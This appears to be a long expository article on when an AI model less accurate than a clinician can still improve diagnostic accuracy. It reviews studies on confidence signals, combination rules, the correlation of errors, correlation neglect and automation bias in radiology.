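| Both | Follow the model when it is sure and the clinician is not | 86.9 |

Going by average accuracy meant siding with the clinician in every disagreement. But the model, though only 73% accurate overall, is 92% accurate on 50 of the scans, and there are 40 scans on which the clinician is barely better than chance. Either party's confidence is enough to identify scans that the clinician should hand over to the model. In this example, using both parties' confidence instead of just one's adds less than one correctly read scan.

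There would be no gain if the clinician and the model found the same scans hard. Suppose the clinician is sure on all 50 scans where the model is sure, and that each party's accuracy depends only on its own confidence. On those 50 scans the clinician is 95% accurate and the model 92%. Where the clinician is unsure, the model is unsure too, and slightly less accurate. The clinician is therefore more likely to be right on every scan, and the model's advice leaves accuracy at 80%.

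Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a combination rule of this general kind for people and image classifiers sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. Including people's confidence ratings made the combined answers more accurate. The combination could also be more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone, even when one was less accurate than the other, as long as the difference stayed within a limit that depends on how correlated their confidence is.

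### A weaker adviser with an excellent confidence signal

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested whether people can use a model's confidence on their own. They studied *metacognitive sensitivity*, or how well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and a value of 1 means it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. A model can be well calibrated without being sensitive. If our model attached 73% confidence to every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but it wouldn't help the clinician decide which answers to trust.

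Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online, without selecting for expertise, and randomly assigned each to one of five simulated advisers. Simulating the advisers let them set accuracy and sensitivity separately. Each participant watched 100 three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and said which colour had the most dots. For each animation, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the adviser's answer and confidence, and could then revise before learning the right answer.

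| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Only the adviser in the last row was less accurate than the people it advised. It was less accurate by two points, but their accuracy rose by 21 points. Participants with this adviser also did significantly better than those whose adviser was 66% accurate but had a sensitivity of 0.89 or lower. Li and Steyvers call such a reversal an *inversion scenario*.

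The last group did so well because the adviser's confidence was nearly always higher when it was right than when it was wrong. The participants could accept its confident answers and otherwise keep their own. If their mistakes were unrelated to the adviser's, someone who did this perfectly would be right on the 55% of questions the adviser got right and on 57% of the remaining 45%, or about 81% in total. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy of a person who is equally likely to be right on every question and switches to the adviser's answer whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than their own. For these figures, the formula gives 78.2%, almost exactly what the participants achieved.

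The experiment is good evidence that people can use a clear confidence signal, but weaker evidence of how much a real model could help. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, the task was artificial, and participants got immediate feedback on every answer, which radiologists seldom get. The adviser in the last row was also better at recognising its mistakes than a real adviser of that accuracy could sensibly be. With four colours to choose from, an adviser that always gives its most probable answer should be right at least a quarter of the time even when it is least confident, because if it were almost always wrong when unsure, it would do better to name another colour. For an adviser that is 55% accurate, this limits sensitivity to about 0.86. At that limit, a person who is right 57% of the time could still improve a lot, to about 74%, by using the advice perfectly.

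The limit is tighter on yes-or-no questions, because an answer known to be wrong can be reversed to give the right one. The most informative confidence ratings our 73% model could give would be 100% on 46 of 100 scans and 50% on the other 54. The clinician would get about 89 scans right by following the model on the 46 and reading the other 54 unaided.

Real models' confidence also tends to get worse as their accuracy falls. Li and Steyvers compared accuracy with sensitivity in 102 variants of older open language models, such as Llama 2, on a reading comprehension test, and found a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.90 among image classifiers. There were exceptions, including three Llama variants with low accuracy and high sensitivity, but a hospital that picks a weaker model shouldn't assume without checking that the model's confidence will make up for its mistakes.

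### Who should do the combining?

Li and Steyvers left the final decision to the participants. A hospital could instead record the clinician's answer before showing them the model's, then use a fixed rule to make the final decision.

*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) supports using a fixed rule. It proves that letting voters influence one another can't improve on the best rule applied to their independent opinions. If a clinician's final answer depends only on the clinician's first answer and the model's, a rule could produce the same final answer from those two answers. The theorem assumes that the influence doesn't change the voters' skills and that each voter contributes only a yes or no. A real clinician may remember that the first reading was a close call, or may look at the scan again and see something new.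 A fixed rule can't use this information unless somebody records it.

Berger and colleagues compared advice with a fixed procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the model's advice decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure, rather than running it live, by pairing up people who had judged the same cases without advice. The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

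The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tree uses more human labour. It needed between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, depending on the dataset, while advice needs one. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra labour, but they don't report what the same amount of human work would achieve without a model. So some of the tree's advantage may come from asking another person.

A calculation for our clinician suggests that the model can still be worth including. Suppose a second clinician is also 80% accurate and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. The tree is then a majority vote of two clinicians and the model. It is right 87.4% of the time and uses an average of 1.36 clinicians per scan. Replacing the model with a third clinician would raise accuracy to 89.6%, but would use an average of 2.32 clinicians per scan, even if the third read only the scans on which the first two disagreed.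 If a hospital had only 1.36 clinicians per scan, it could use this three-clinician vote on about 27% of its scans. One clinician would read each of the others, and overall accuracy would be only 82.6%. The tree is more accurate with the same number of clinicians because the weaker model helps identify which scans need a second clinician.

However, people's mistakes are related to a model's, and this matters more when the model is weak. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person and the model disagreed, the second person sided with the model 71% of the time if the model was right and 53% of the time if it was wrong. The second person presumably sided with a wrong model so often because cases that misled the model were often hard for people too. By comparison, people who received advice accepted only 20% of the wrong advice.

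The tree still did better because the models in these datasets were mostly more accurate than the people. With our weaker model, the result reverses. Even if the model's mistakes were unrelated to the first clinician's, a second clinician who sided with the model at rates of 71% and 53% would lower accuracy from 80% to about 78.9%, whereas advice accepted at the measured rates would raise it to 80.6%. A second clinician who was 80% accurate on the disputed scans would do much better, so a hospital would want to measure its clinicians' accuracy on those scans in particular.

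In one of the ten datasets, the model was less accurate than the people. Laypeople judged whether book reviews were positive or negative with 88% accuracy, compared with 84% for the model, and the tree beat advice by about 2.2 points, using 1.22 people per case. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were only 51% accurate without help, so asking one of them to settle a disagreement was little better than tossing a coin. In three of the seven versions of that task with extra information from the model, the tree did worse than advice.

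A rule for combining answers can use more information in open-ended diagnosis than in a yes-or-no question, because each party can list several diseases in order of likelihood. If a physician's first choice is pneumonia and second choice is a blood clot in the lung, and the model's first choice is the clot, their overlap is a reason to overrule the physician's first choice. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined over 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, or groups of only one kind. This is weaker evidence about a lone clinician with a less accurate model, because a group can gain even from a weak member's vote alone. For example, if two equally good physicians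 disagree, any model that does better than chance on the cases that divide them can usefully break the tie.

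## How large can the accuracy gap be before the benefit disappears?

So far, the model has mostly been 7 points less accurate than the clinician, but a hospital may have to choose among models that are 3, 10 or 20 points less accurate than its staff. The largest gap at which a model's advice still helps depends on how closely the model's judgements follow the clinician's and how much weight the model's judgements get in the final decision, so no single limit applies to every case.

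### Two noisy judges

Steyvers and colleagues based their combination rule on a statistical model of how a person and an image classifier choose labels. In the model, each has an internal score for every possible label. The right label's score is higher on average, but every score contains noise, so a wrong label sometimes has the highest score. The classifier's scores are easy to get because it gives a probability for every label. Steyvers and colleagues infer the person's hidden scores from the label the person picks and a confidence rating of low, medium or high.

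The expert's *strength*, *s*ₕ, is the average distance between the right label's score and a wrong label's, in units of the noise. The model's strength, *s*ₘ, is defined the same way. The noise in their scores has a correlation *ρ*, which is positive if the same things mislead both. For example, a harmless shadow that looks like a tumour might raise both scores for "disease".

A fixed combination rule can add the two parties' scores for each label, giving each party some weight, and choose the label with the highest total. Steyvers and colleagues give a formula for the strength of the best such combination. With equal noise on both sides, it rearranges to

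*s*² = *s*ₕ² + (*s*ₘ − *ρs*ₕ)² / (1 − *ρ*²).

The first term is the square of the expert's strength, and the second is what the model adds. The second term is never negative, so the best combination is never less accurate than the expert alone, however weak the model. The model adds nothing only when *s*ₘ equals *ρs*ₕ. A model has this strength if its scores are the expert's scores plus noise, in which case they contain no information the expert lacks.

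With two possible labels, a party of strength *s* has accuracy Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. Alone, a specialist with a strength of 1.5 is right 85.6% of the time and a model with a strength of 1.0 is right 76.0% of the time, a gap of almost 10 points. If their noise is uncorrelated, the best combination of the two is right 89.9% of the time. If the correlation is 0.4, it is right 86.5% of the time, so most of the gain is lost. At a correlation of two thirds, the model is only a noisy copy of the specialist, so combining them gains nothing.

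The gain returns at still higher correlations. At 0.9, the best combination is right 88.6% of the time. The model's weight is then negative, so a higher model score for disease counts as evidence that the patient is healthy. This works mathematically because a weak model that shares nearly all the specialist's noise is a good gauge of that noise, which the rule can then subtract. Steyvers and colleagues note that a higher correlation can help in this way when the two parties differ greatly in ability. But the rule needs a very precise estimate of the correlation, and few clinicians would accept advice that they had to reverse.

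If the model's weight has to be positive, the model helps only when its strength is more than *ρ* times the expert's. The model can therefore be up to 19 points less accurate than our specialist when the correlation *ρ* is 0.4, and up to 8 points less accurate when it is 0.7.

### Giving both parties equal weight

A hospital that doesn't know the best weights might simply add the two scores. The strengths then add up to *s*ₕ + *s*ₘ, while the noise in the total grows to √(2(1 + *ρ*)) times the noise in one score. The combination is more accurate than the expert only if

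*s*ₘ/*s*ₕ > √(2(1 + *ρ*)) − 1.

So the model needs at least 41% of the expert's strength if their noise is unrelated, 67% if the correlation is 0.4 and 84% if it is 0.7. For our specialist, these limits correspond to accuracy gaps of about 19, 9 and 4 points.

With two possible labels, adding the expert's and the model's scores is the same as following whichever is more confident, where confidence is the difference between the two scores each one gives. This rule gives the model too much weight, because a given difference between its scores is less reliable evidence than the same difference between the expert's.

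Calibration, described in the previous section, corrects part of this. If each party converts its scores into calibrated probabilities, the weaker party's probabilities will be less extreme, so its answer will be chosen in fewer disagreements. Adding the two parties' log-odds is then the best possible rule if their noise is unrelated. If their noise is correlated, adding the log-odds counts shared evidence twice, and a large enough accuracy gap again removes the benefit.

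The table shows how far behind the 85.6% specialist a model can be before each rule stops helping.

| Correlation | Best weights, none of them negative | Adding calibrated log-odds | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any model better than chance | Any model better than chance | 19 points |
| 0.4 | 19 points | 12 points | 9 points |
| 0.7 | 8 points | 5 points | 4 points |

The rules differ most when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.7, even a hospital that knows the best weights can gain little from a model 8 points less accurate than the specialist, and the cruder rules help only if the model is nearly as accurate as the specialist.

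At a correlation of 0.4, the 76% model is slightly too inaccurate to help when it gets the same weight as the specialist. Adding their scores gives an accuracy of 85.5%, which is 0.1 percentage points below the specialist alone. The model gives some gain at any weight between zero and 0.96 times the specialist's, and the best weight is about 0.36 times the specialist's. A hospital unsure of the right weight can therefore choose a low one and still benefit. If the correlation were 0.6, the model's weight would have to be below 0.24 times the specialist's.

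For the clinician with 80% accuracy in the earlier sections, the equal-weight limits are gaps of about 16, 8.5 and 4 points. A model 7 points behind helps under equal weighting as long as the correlation between its scores and the clinician's is below about 0.49. The correlation between their mistakes is lower than the correlation between their scores. For this clinician and model, a score correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.23.

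The distinct model from earlier shares 12 mistakes with the clinician, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their scores. Weighting the two scores equally would lower the clinician's accuracy to about 79%, and the best weights would raise it only to 80.3%. The clinician who reached 81.5% with that model must have used information beyond the two scores, such as from a second look at the scan.

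The limit on the gap varies less when expressed as a ratio of strengths than in points of accuracy. At a correlation of 0.4, an expert who is 60% accurate benefits from an equally weighted model only if the model's accuracy is within about 3 points of the expert's. For an expert who is 99% accurate, the limit is about 5 points, though a model that far behind makes nearly six times as many mistakes as the expert.

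### When two people decide together

The 41% figure first appeared in research on pairs of people. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed two people the same pair of brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person said which display it was in, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity by how steeply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. Sensitivity corresponds to strength in the model above.

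They compared four accounts of what the two people might be doing:

- If the pair settles disagreements by tossing a coin, its sensitivity is the average of its members'.
- If the pair learns who is better and always follows that person, it equals the better member's.
- If the two share how confident they are on each trial, it is the sum of their sensitivities divided by √2, which is the equal-weight rule with unrelated noise.
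- If each can pass on what they saw together with how reliable it is, it is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, which is the best combination with unrelated noise.

In the first experiment, the members of each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivity, and the pairs did significantly better than their better members. That ruled out the accounts in which pairs settle disagreements by tossing a coin or by following the better member. The other two accounts predict almost the same result for similar people, so Bahrami and colleagues ran another experiment with 11 more pairs, in which they secretly added noise to one or both members' displays on random trials. When only one member's display was noisy, the pairs no longer reliably beat their better members. In most cases where the weaker member had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the better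 member would have done alone.

The confidence-sharing model predicts that a pair will break even, doing only as well as its stronger member, when the weaker member has 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. A straight line fitted to the results puts the break-even point at about 43%, close to the prediction.

Two further experiments tested what the pairs needed to benefit from working together. When 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, they did no better than their better members, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In the other experiment, 11 pairs could talk and still gained, although they never learned the right answer. Knowing who had been right before couldn't replace knowing how sure the other person was on the current trial.

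If a hospital tests a model before using it and gives its advice a lower weight, the model has to be much less accurate before it stops being useful. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that people with very different sensitivities should avoid collaborating and rely on the more sensitive one. That advice is too strong for an expert with a model, because their participants didn't know whose display was noisy on a given trial and so couldn't discount the right person.

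Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced the benefit with pairs of people who never interacted, by taking the more confident person's answer to each question. But on questions that most people got wrong, this rule did worse than the better individual, because the more confident person tended to share the common mistake. The same could happen if a clinician and a model both tend to mistake the same harmless shadow for disease.

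### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

A 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers tested whether similar accuracy matters among doctors too. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the researchers took more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses, made by over 140 doctors for earlier studies, and combined them in simulated groups using two rules. One rule took the most confident doctor's diagnosis, and the other took the majority's. Both could beat the best doctor in the group, but only if the doctors were similarly accurate, and both did worse than that doctor when accuracies differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different ability.

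Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, found that the same condition applied to reading images of the lower spine. In one dataset, 13 chiropractors and radiologists each read 300 X-rays, of which 50 showed a serious abnormality. In the other, 14 read magnetic resonance images in sets of 100. The researchers formed every possible group of three readers and took each group's majority decision.

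A fair test has to identify the best reader before seeing the results, so they used 70% of the images to find the best reader in each group and to measure how similar its three readers were. They then compared the majority with that reader on the remaining 30%, and repeated the split 500 times for each group. They scored accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which weights diseased and healthy cases equally.

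Neither rule in these studies accounts for how accurate each doctor is. Majority voting gives every doctor one vote, and the other rule follows the most confident doctor. The results are therefore evidence about the equal-weight column of the table, and they don't show that a less accurate doctor has nothing to contribute. The studies also concern doctors, who may resemble one another more than they resemble an AI model.

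### How correlated are people and machines?

Steyvers and colleagues measured this with 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They showed each photograph at four levels of distortion, for a total of 4,800 images. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications, with at least six people judging each image. Recognising a bear takes no special training, so the participants weren't experts in the sense that a radiologist is.

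The machines were five neural networks: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogleNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. The researchers retrained each network on distorted images for different lengths of time, producing versions whose accuracy ranged from well below human level to above it.

Different images were hard for people and for networks. On some images, all six people had low confidence and at most one was right, while at least four of the five networks were right. On others, all six people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. The correlation between a person's scores and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

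If those figures carried over to a hospital, a weaker model could help a radiologist more than a colleague slightly stronger than the model. Under equal weighting, a colleague would need 84% of the radiologist's strength to help, while a model would need only 67%. But the 0.4 figure comes from five image networks tested on distorted photographs, and a hospital can't assume that its own model's judgments are as independent of its staff's.

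Steyvers and colleagues tested how large the accuracy gap could be in 320 comparisons, crossing the four levels of distortion, four amounts of retraining and 20 pairings of networks. In each, they checked whether a person paired with a network was more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The mixed pair was more accurate than both only when the gap between the person's and the network's accuracy was fairly small. According to their formula, the gap could be larger if people's and networks' scores were unrelated, but there would still be a limit.

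Steyvers and colleagues' standard is harder to meet than beating one expert, because a second person also helps. Suppose our 85.6% specialist works with an equally accurate colleague, and their scores have a correlation of 0.7. The best combination of the two is right 87.5% of the time. The specialist and the 76% model, with a correlation of 0.4, are right 86.5% of the time. Adding the model improves on the specialist alone, but the pair doesn't meet the standard because it is less accurate than the two specialists.

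In this example, a model's accuracy has to be within about 6 points of the specialist's for it to be a better partner than the colleague, but only within 19 points to help the specialist at all under the best weights. The 6-point limit is therefore a poor guide to when a model stops helping a lone expert. It matters to a hospital choosing whether to pay for a model or a second reader, and a second radiologist usually costs far more.

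AlexNet was the clearest failure, with accuracy so low that a person paired with it did not always do better than two people. This leaves open whether the pairing still did better than one person alone, which is what a clinician without a colleague would want to know.

In some of the experiment's comparisons, the network was also less accurate than the person, but pairing a person with the network still gave better results than pairing them with another person. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that an algorithm needn't match human accuracy to be useful, and that designers should make its judgements as independent of people's as possible.

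A formula produced all these combined answers, without anyone seeing the network's answer and deciding what to do with it. The researchers also gave the formula a lot of help by fitting it to the right answers for three quarters of the images. They tested it on the rest.

### If nobody knows how good the model is

A hospital that has just installed a model may have no such records. It can easily run the model on thousands of old scans and count how often the model and the radiologists agree. Finding out which diagnoses were correct is much harder, because that may take biopsies or years of follow-up.

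*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* calculates how much this ignorance reduces accuracy. It considers an expert who estimates a number, such as the probability of an event, and is scored by average squared error. Like the examples in this section but unlike Steyvers and colleagues' test, it compares the assisted expert with the same expert alone.

An expert who knows exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth and to the expert's own estimates can benefit from any new information the model provides. This matches the best-weights formula, in which the only useless model is one whose estimates are the expert's with noise added.

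An expert may know how their estimates vary with the model's, but not how closely the model's estimates follow the truth. The expert wants a rule that never does worse than ignoring the model and sometimes does better. If the model's errors are unrelated to the expert's, or tend to go the opposite way, the expert only has to be sure that the model's estimates follow the truth to some minimum degree. The expert can then give the model a small weight based on that minimum.

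If the errors tend to go the same way, such a rule exists only when

*γ* < *δ* × (the share of variation in the expert's estimates that is error).

Here *γ* is the largest possible covariance between the expert's and the model's errors, and *δ* is the smallest possible covariance between the model's estimates and the truth. (Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together.) If error makes up 20% of the variation in the expert's estimates, *γ* has to be less than a fifth of *δ*. For a better expert, whose error makes up only 5% of the variation, *γ* has to be less than a twentieth of *δ*.

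The more accurate the expert, the less shared error the model can have before the benefit disappears. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the square of the distance from this limit, so it shrinks quickly near it. When the expert's and the model's errors go the same way, the paper suggests that using the model mostly makes up for the expert's weakness, and it describes this as a move towards automation rather than complementarity.

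This standard is demanding, and a rule that fails it may still help on average in the situations a hospital is likely to meet. But the standard explains why the same model, paired with the same expert, would be useful to someone with good records but can be risky for someone without them.

### A model that is good at one thing

The limits so far assume that neither the clinician's accuracy nor the model's varies from case to case. They don't apply if the clinician hands the model only the kind of scan it reads well.

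Suppose a model is 95% accurate at telling whether a wrist is broken and 50% accurate on all other scans. If wrists make up a fifth of the hospital's scans, the model's overall accuracy is 59%, which is 21 points below our clinician's. The equal-weight limit for this clinician is 16 points even with unrelated noise, so adding the two scores on every scan looks like a bad idea. But if the clinician is also 80% accurate on wrists, letting the model decide only the wrist scans raises overall accuracy from 80% to 83%.

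The accuracy gap therefore matters only on cases where the model influences the expert's decision. A hospital that measures only the average gap across all its scans could reject a model that is better than its staff at part of the work.

### The correlation can change

The calculations also treat *ρ* as fixed. This is reasonable if the clinician and the model work separately, but less so if the clinician sees the model's output before answering, or uses the model for months and begins to interpret scans as the model does.

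*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring people's accuracy separately on the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If accuracy rises on the first group and falls on the second, people's judgements have moved closer to the model's, even if their overall accuracy hasn't changed. A fixed rule that combines the two sets of judgements then has less independent information to use.

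With the distinct model, for instance, the clinician alone is right on 65 of the 73 scans that the model reads correctly and on 15 of the 27 that it misreads. If these figures changed to 69 and 11 after some months of working with the model, the clinician would still get 80 scans right, so overall accuracy would not reveal the change. But the model could then correct only 4 of the clinician's mistakes, down from 8. The highest accuracy possible from choosing between their answers would fall from 88% to 84%, although the clinician would still be 7 points more accurate than the model.

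A clinician who combines the two judgements intuitively faces a related problem, since they may have already used much of the model's evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a person who treats all of the model's evidence as new is certain to gain only if less than half of it overlaps with their own.

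## When does a weaker model make the expert worse?

An ideal reasoner, who gives the model's answers the right weight, can't lose accuracy on average by seeing them, however weak the model is. If advice makes a real clinician less accurate, the cause must be how the clinician uses it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses this as an equation:

change in performance = value of the model's information − penalty for misuse.

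The value is how much the model's information would reduce the error of an ideal reasoner who already had all of the expert's information. The penalty is how far the expert's answers are from the ideal reasoner's. For example, if the expert estimates the size of a tumour and errors are squared, the penalty is the average squared distance between the expert's estimates and the ideal ones. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. A weak model often has little value to an expert, so even a modest penalty can exceed it.

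The equation assumes that experts working alone make the best possible use of what they know. It also leaves out the time spent reading advice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The paper focuses on one kind of misuse, *correlation neglect*, which means treating shared evidence as independent confirmation. Suppose a clinician suspects a tumour because of a shadow on a scan, and the model gives a high probability of a tumour because of the same shadow. The clinician takes this as a second opinion and becomes much more confident, although the model has added almost no new information.

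The paper measures the effect using a hypothetical large pool of equally informative cues about each case, some of which the expert has and some of which the model has. The *information overlap*, *λ*, is the share of the model's cues that the expert already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the model's cues are new to the expert, to 1, when none are.

The *precision* of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and it grows in proportion to the number of cues the source has. Let *τ*ₕ be the expert's precision and *τ*ₘ the model's. There is also a prior precision, *τ*₀, for what anyone would know before looking at the case. The expert's expected squared error without advice is 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ). With advice, an expert who treats all of the model's evidence as new has an expected squared error of

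1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₘ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₘ.

The first term is the error there would be if the expert and the model really had no evidence in common. The second is the extra error caused by the evidence they share.

If the overlap is below one half, this error is always lower than the expert's error alone, so even a very weak model helps. If the overlap is above one half, the model helps only if

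*τ*ₘ > (*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ)(2*λ* − 1).

The table gives three examples in which the prior precision and the expert's precision are both 1, so the expert's error without advice is 0.500. All three models are weaker than the expert.

| Model's precision | Overlap | Model's error alone | Value to an ideal reasoner | Penalty for double counting | Advised expert's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.472 |
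| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.507 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.526 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.488 |

The models in the first two rows are equally accurate, but only the one with the lower overlap helps the expert. At an overlap of 0.67, a model needs a precision above 0.68 to help. The model in the last row helps because its precision is above that threshold.

The cut-off is one half because, at that overlap, an expert with correlation neglect gives a very weak model exactly twice the best weight, which is about enough to cancel the benefit of its advice. If a share *λ* of the model's evidence is old, the best weight is 1 − *λ* times what it would be if all the evidence were new, but this expert gives the model full weight, as if all of it were new. As the weight rises from zero, the expert's error falls until the weight reaches the best value, then rises, and is back where it started at about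 twice the best value.

In this example, no weaker model can help such an expert if the overlap is above 0.75, because the model would need higher precision than the expert. Only an ideal or more sceptical reasoner could then benefit from a weaker model's advice.

Overlap equals *ρ*, the correlation between the expert's and the model's errors from the previous section, divided by the ratio of the model's strength to the expert's. At the correlation of about 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues found, a model as strong as the expert has an overlap of about 0.4, and a model half as strong has an overlap of about 0.8. So if the correlation stays the same, a weaker model's overlap is more likely to be above the cut-off.

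The paper predicts that overlap, rather than correlation, will stay roughly constant as models improve, because a better model draws more cues from the same pool of data and so picks up new and familiar cues in the same proportions. If so, a hospital could reduce the overlap only by giving the model a different kind of data or by changing what its clinicians look at. Nobody has yet measured this kind of overlap between clinicians and their models.

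The thresholds also depend on the assumptions that signals follow a normal distribution, that error is measured as squared error, and that the expert knows how precise each source is. The last assumption matters a great deal when the model is weak. Suppose the expert in the first row wrongly believes that the model's precision is 1, the same as the expert's own, when it is 0.5. The advised expert's error then rises from 0.472 to 0.544, which is worse than having no advice, even though the overlap is below one half.

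### How radiologists combine a model's evidence with their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured how experts weigh a model's predictions. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the model's probabilities for various abnormalities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The model used only the X-ray.

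Most of the radiologists read each patient's case once. To compare the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the model, the researchers had 33 radiologists read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a case. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the model and then with it. The researchers treated the pooled opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer and compared the radiologists' probabilities with it.

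On a scale from 0 to 1, the radiologists' probabilities were off by 0.22 on average. Access to the clinical history reduced this error by 4%. Access to the model's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the radiologists moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the model's.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the model gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. They also improved the judgments of radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, and worsened the judgments of those who would have been confident that the abnormality was absent.

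This experiment mostly tested a stronger model, which was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well probabilities separate diseased from healthy cases. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much an expert would lose by listening to a weaker model. It is better evidence of the mistakes experts make when combining evidence. There's no obvious reason they would stop making those mistakes with a weaker model, and its advice would do less to offset them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which a radiologist's own accuracy didn't predict the effect of advice, so the 22% who were more accurate than the model don't appear to have fared worse with it than the others.

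An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to their own evidence and 1 to whatever the model adds to it. The radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the model's. They underweighted the model even though their training materials described it as comparable to board-certified radiologists, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

The radiologists also appeared to neglect the correlation between the model's prediction and what they had seen themselves. Agarwal and colleagues compared three accounts of how radiologists updated their beliefs, and the account in which they treated the two as independent fitted best by a wide margin.

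These two mistakes need not cancel, even though one gives the model too little weight and the other too much, because correlation neglect can also push an expert in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist puts the probability for one patient at 50% because of a shadow, and the model puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the model's 30% is evidence of disease, because it is three times the usual rate. A radiologist who treated it as independent would raise their estimate from 50% to 79%, or to 59% if they gave it only 26% of the proper weight. But if the model has detected the same shadow and treats it as weaker evidence of disease than the radiologist does, the radiologist should go below 50%.

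Something like this happened in the experiment. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it made the radiologists raise their own probabilities on average, whereas by the researchers' calculations an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers divided the readings into three groups according to what neglecting the correlation should do:

| What correlation neglect should do | Share of readings | Change in average error with the model | Estimated change for an ideal reasoner |
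|---|---|---|---|
| Move the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 | −0.238 |
| Move the radiologist the right way, but perhaps too far | 53.8% | +0.033 | −0.009 |
| Move the radiologist the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 | −0.083 |

Weighted by their share of the readings, the changes in the radiologists' error add up to almost exactly zero. For the ideal reasoner, they add up to a reduction of about 0.08, more than a third of the average error. The model's predictions could therefore have helped the radiologists a lot, but the radiologists lost nearly all of that benefit by misusing them.

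### When the advice is wrong

Other researchers have studied misuse by deliberately giving experts wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

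| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy when the advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. They show that the suggestions had a strong influence, and that experience weakened it without removing it. People often cite the figures as the harm that wrong advice does, but to know whether the radiologists would have done better alone, we would need their unaided accuracy on the same mammograms.

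With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists would have rated about 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 64%, and the inexperienced 62%. The advice would have hurt any radiologist whose accuracy without it was higher than their group's figure. For example, a very experienced radiologist who could have rated 78% correctly alone would have done worse with these suggestions, which were 70% accurate.

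In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision-support system were 62.5% accurate when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested the wrong one.

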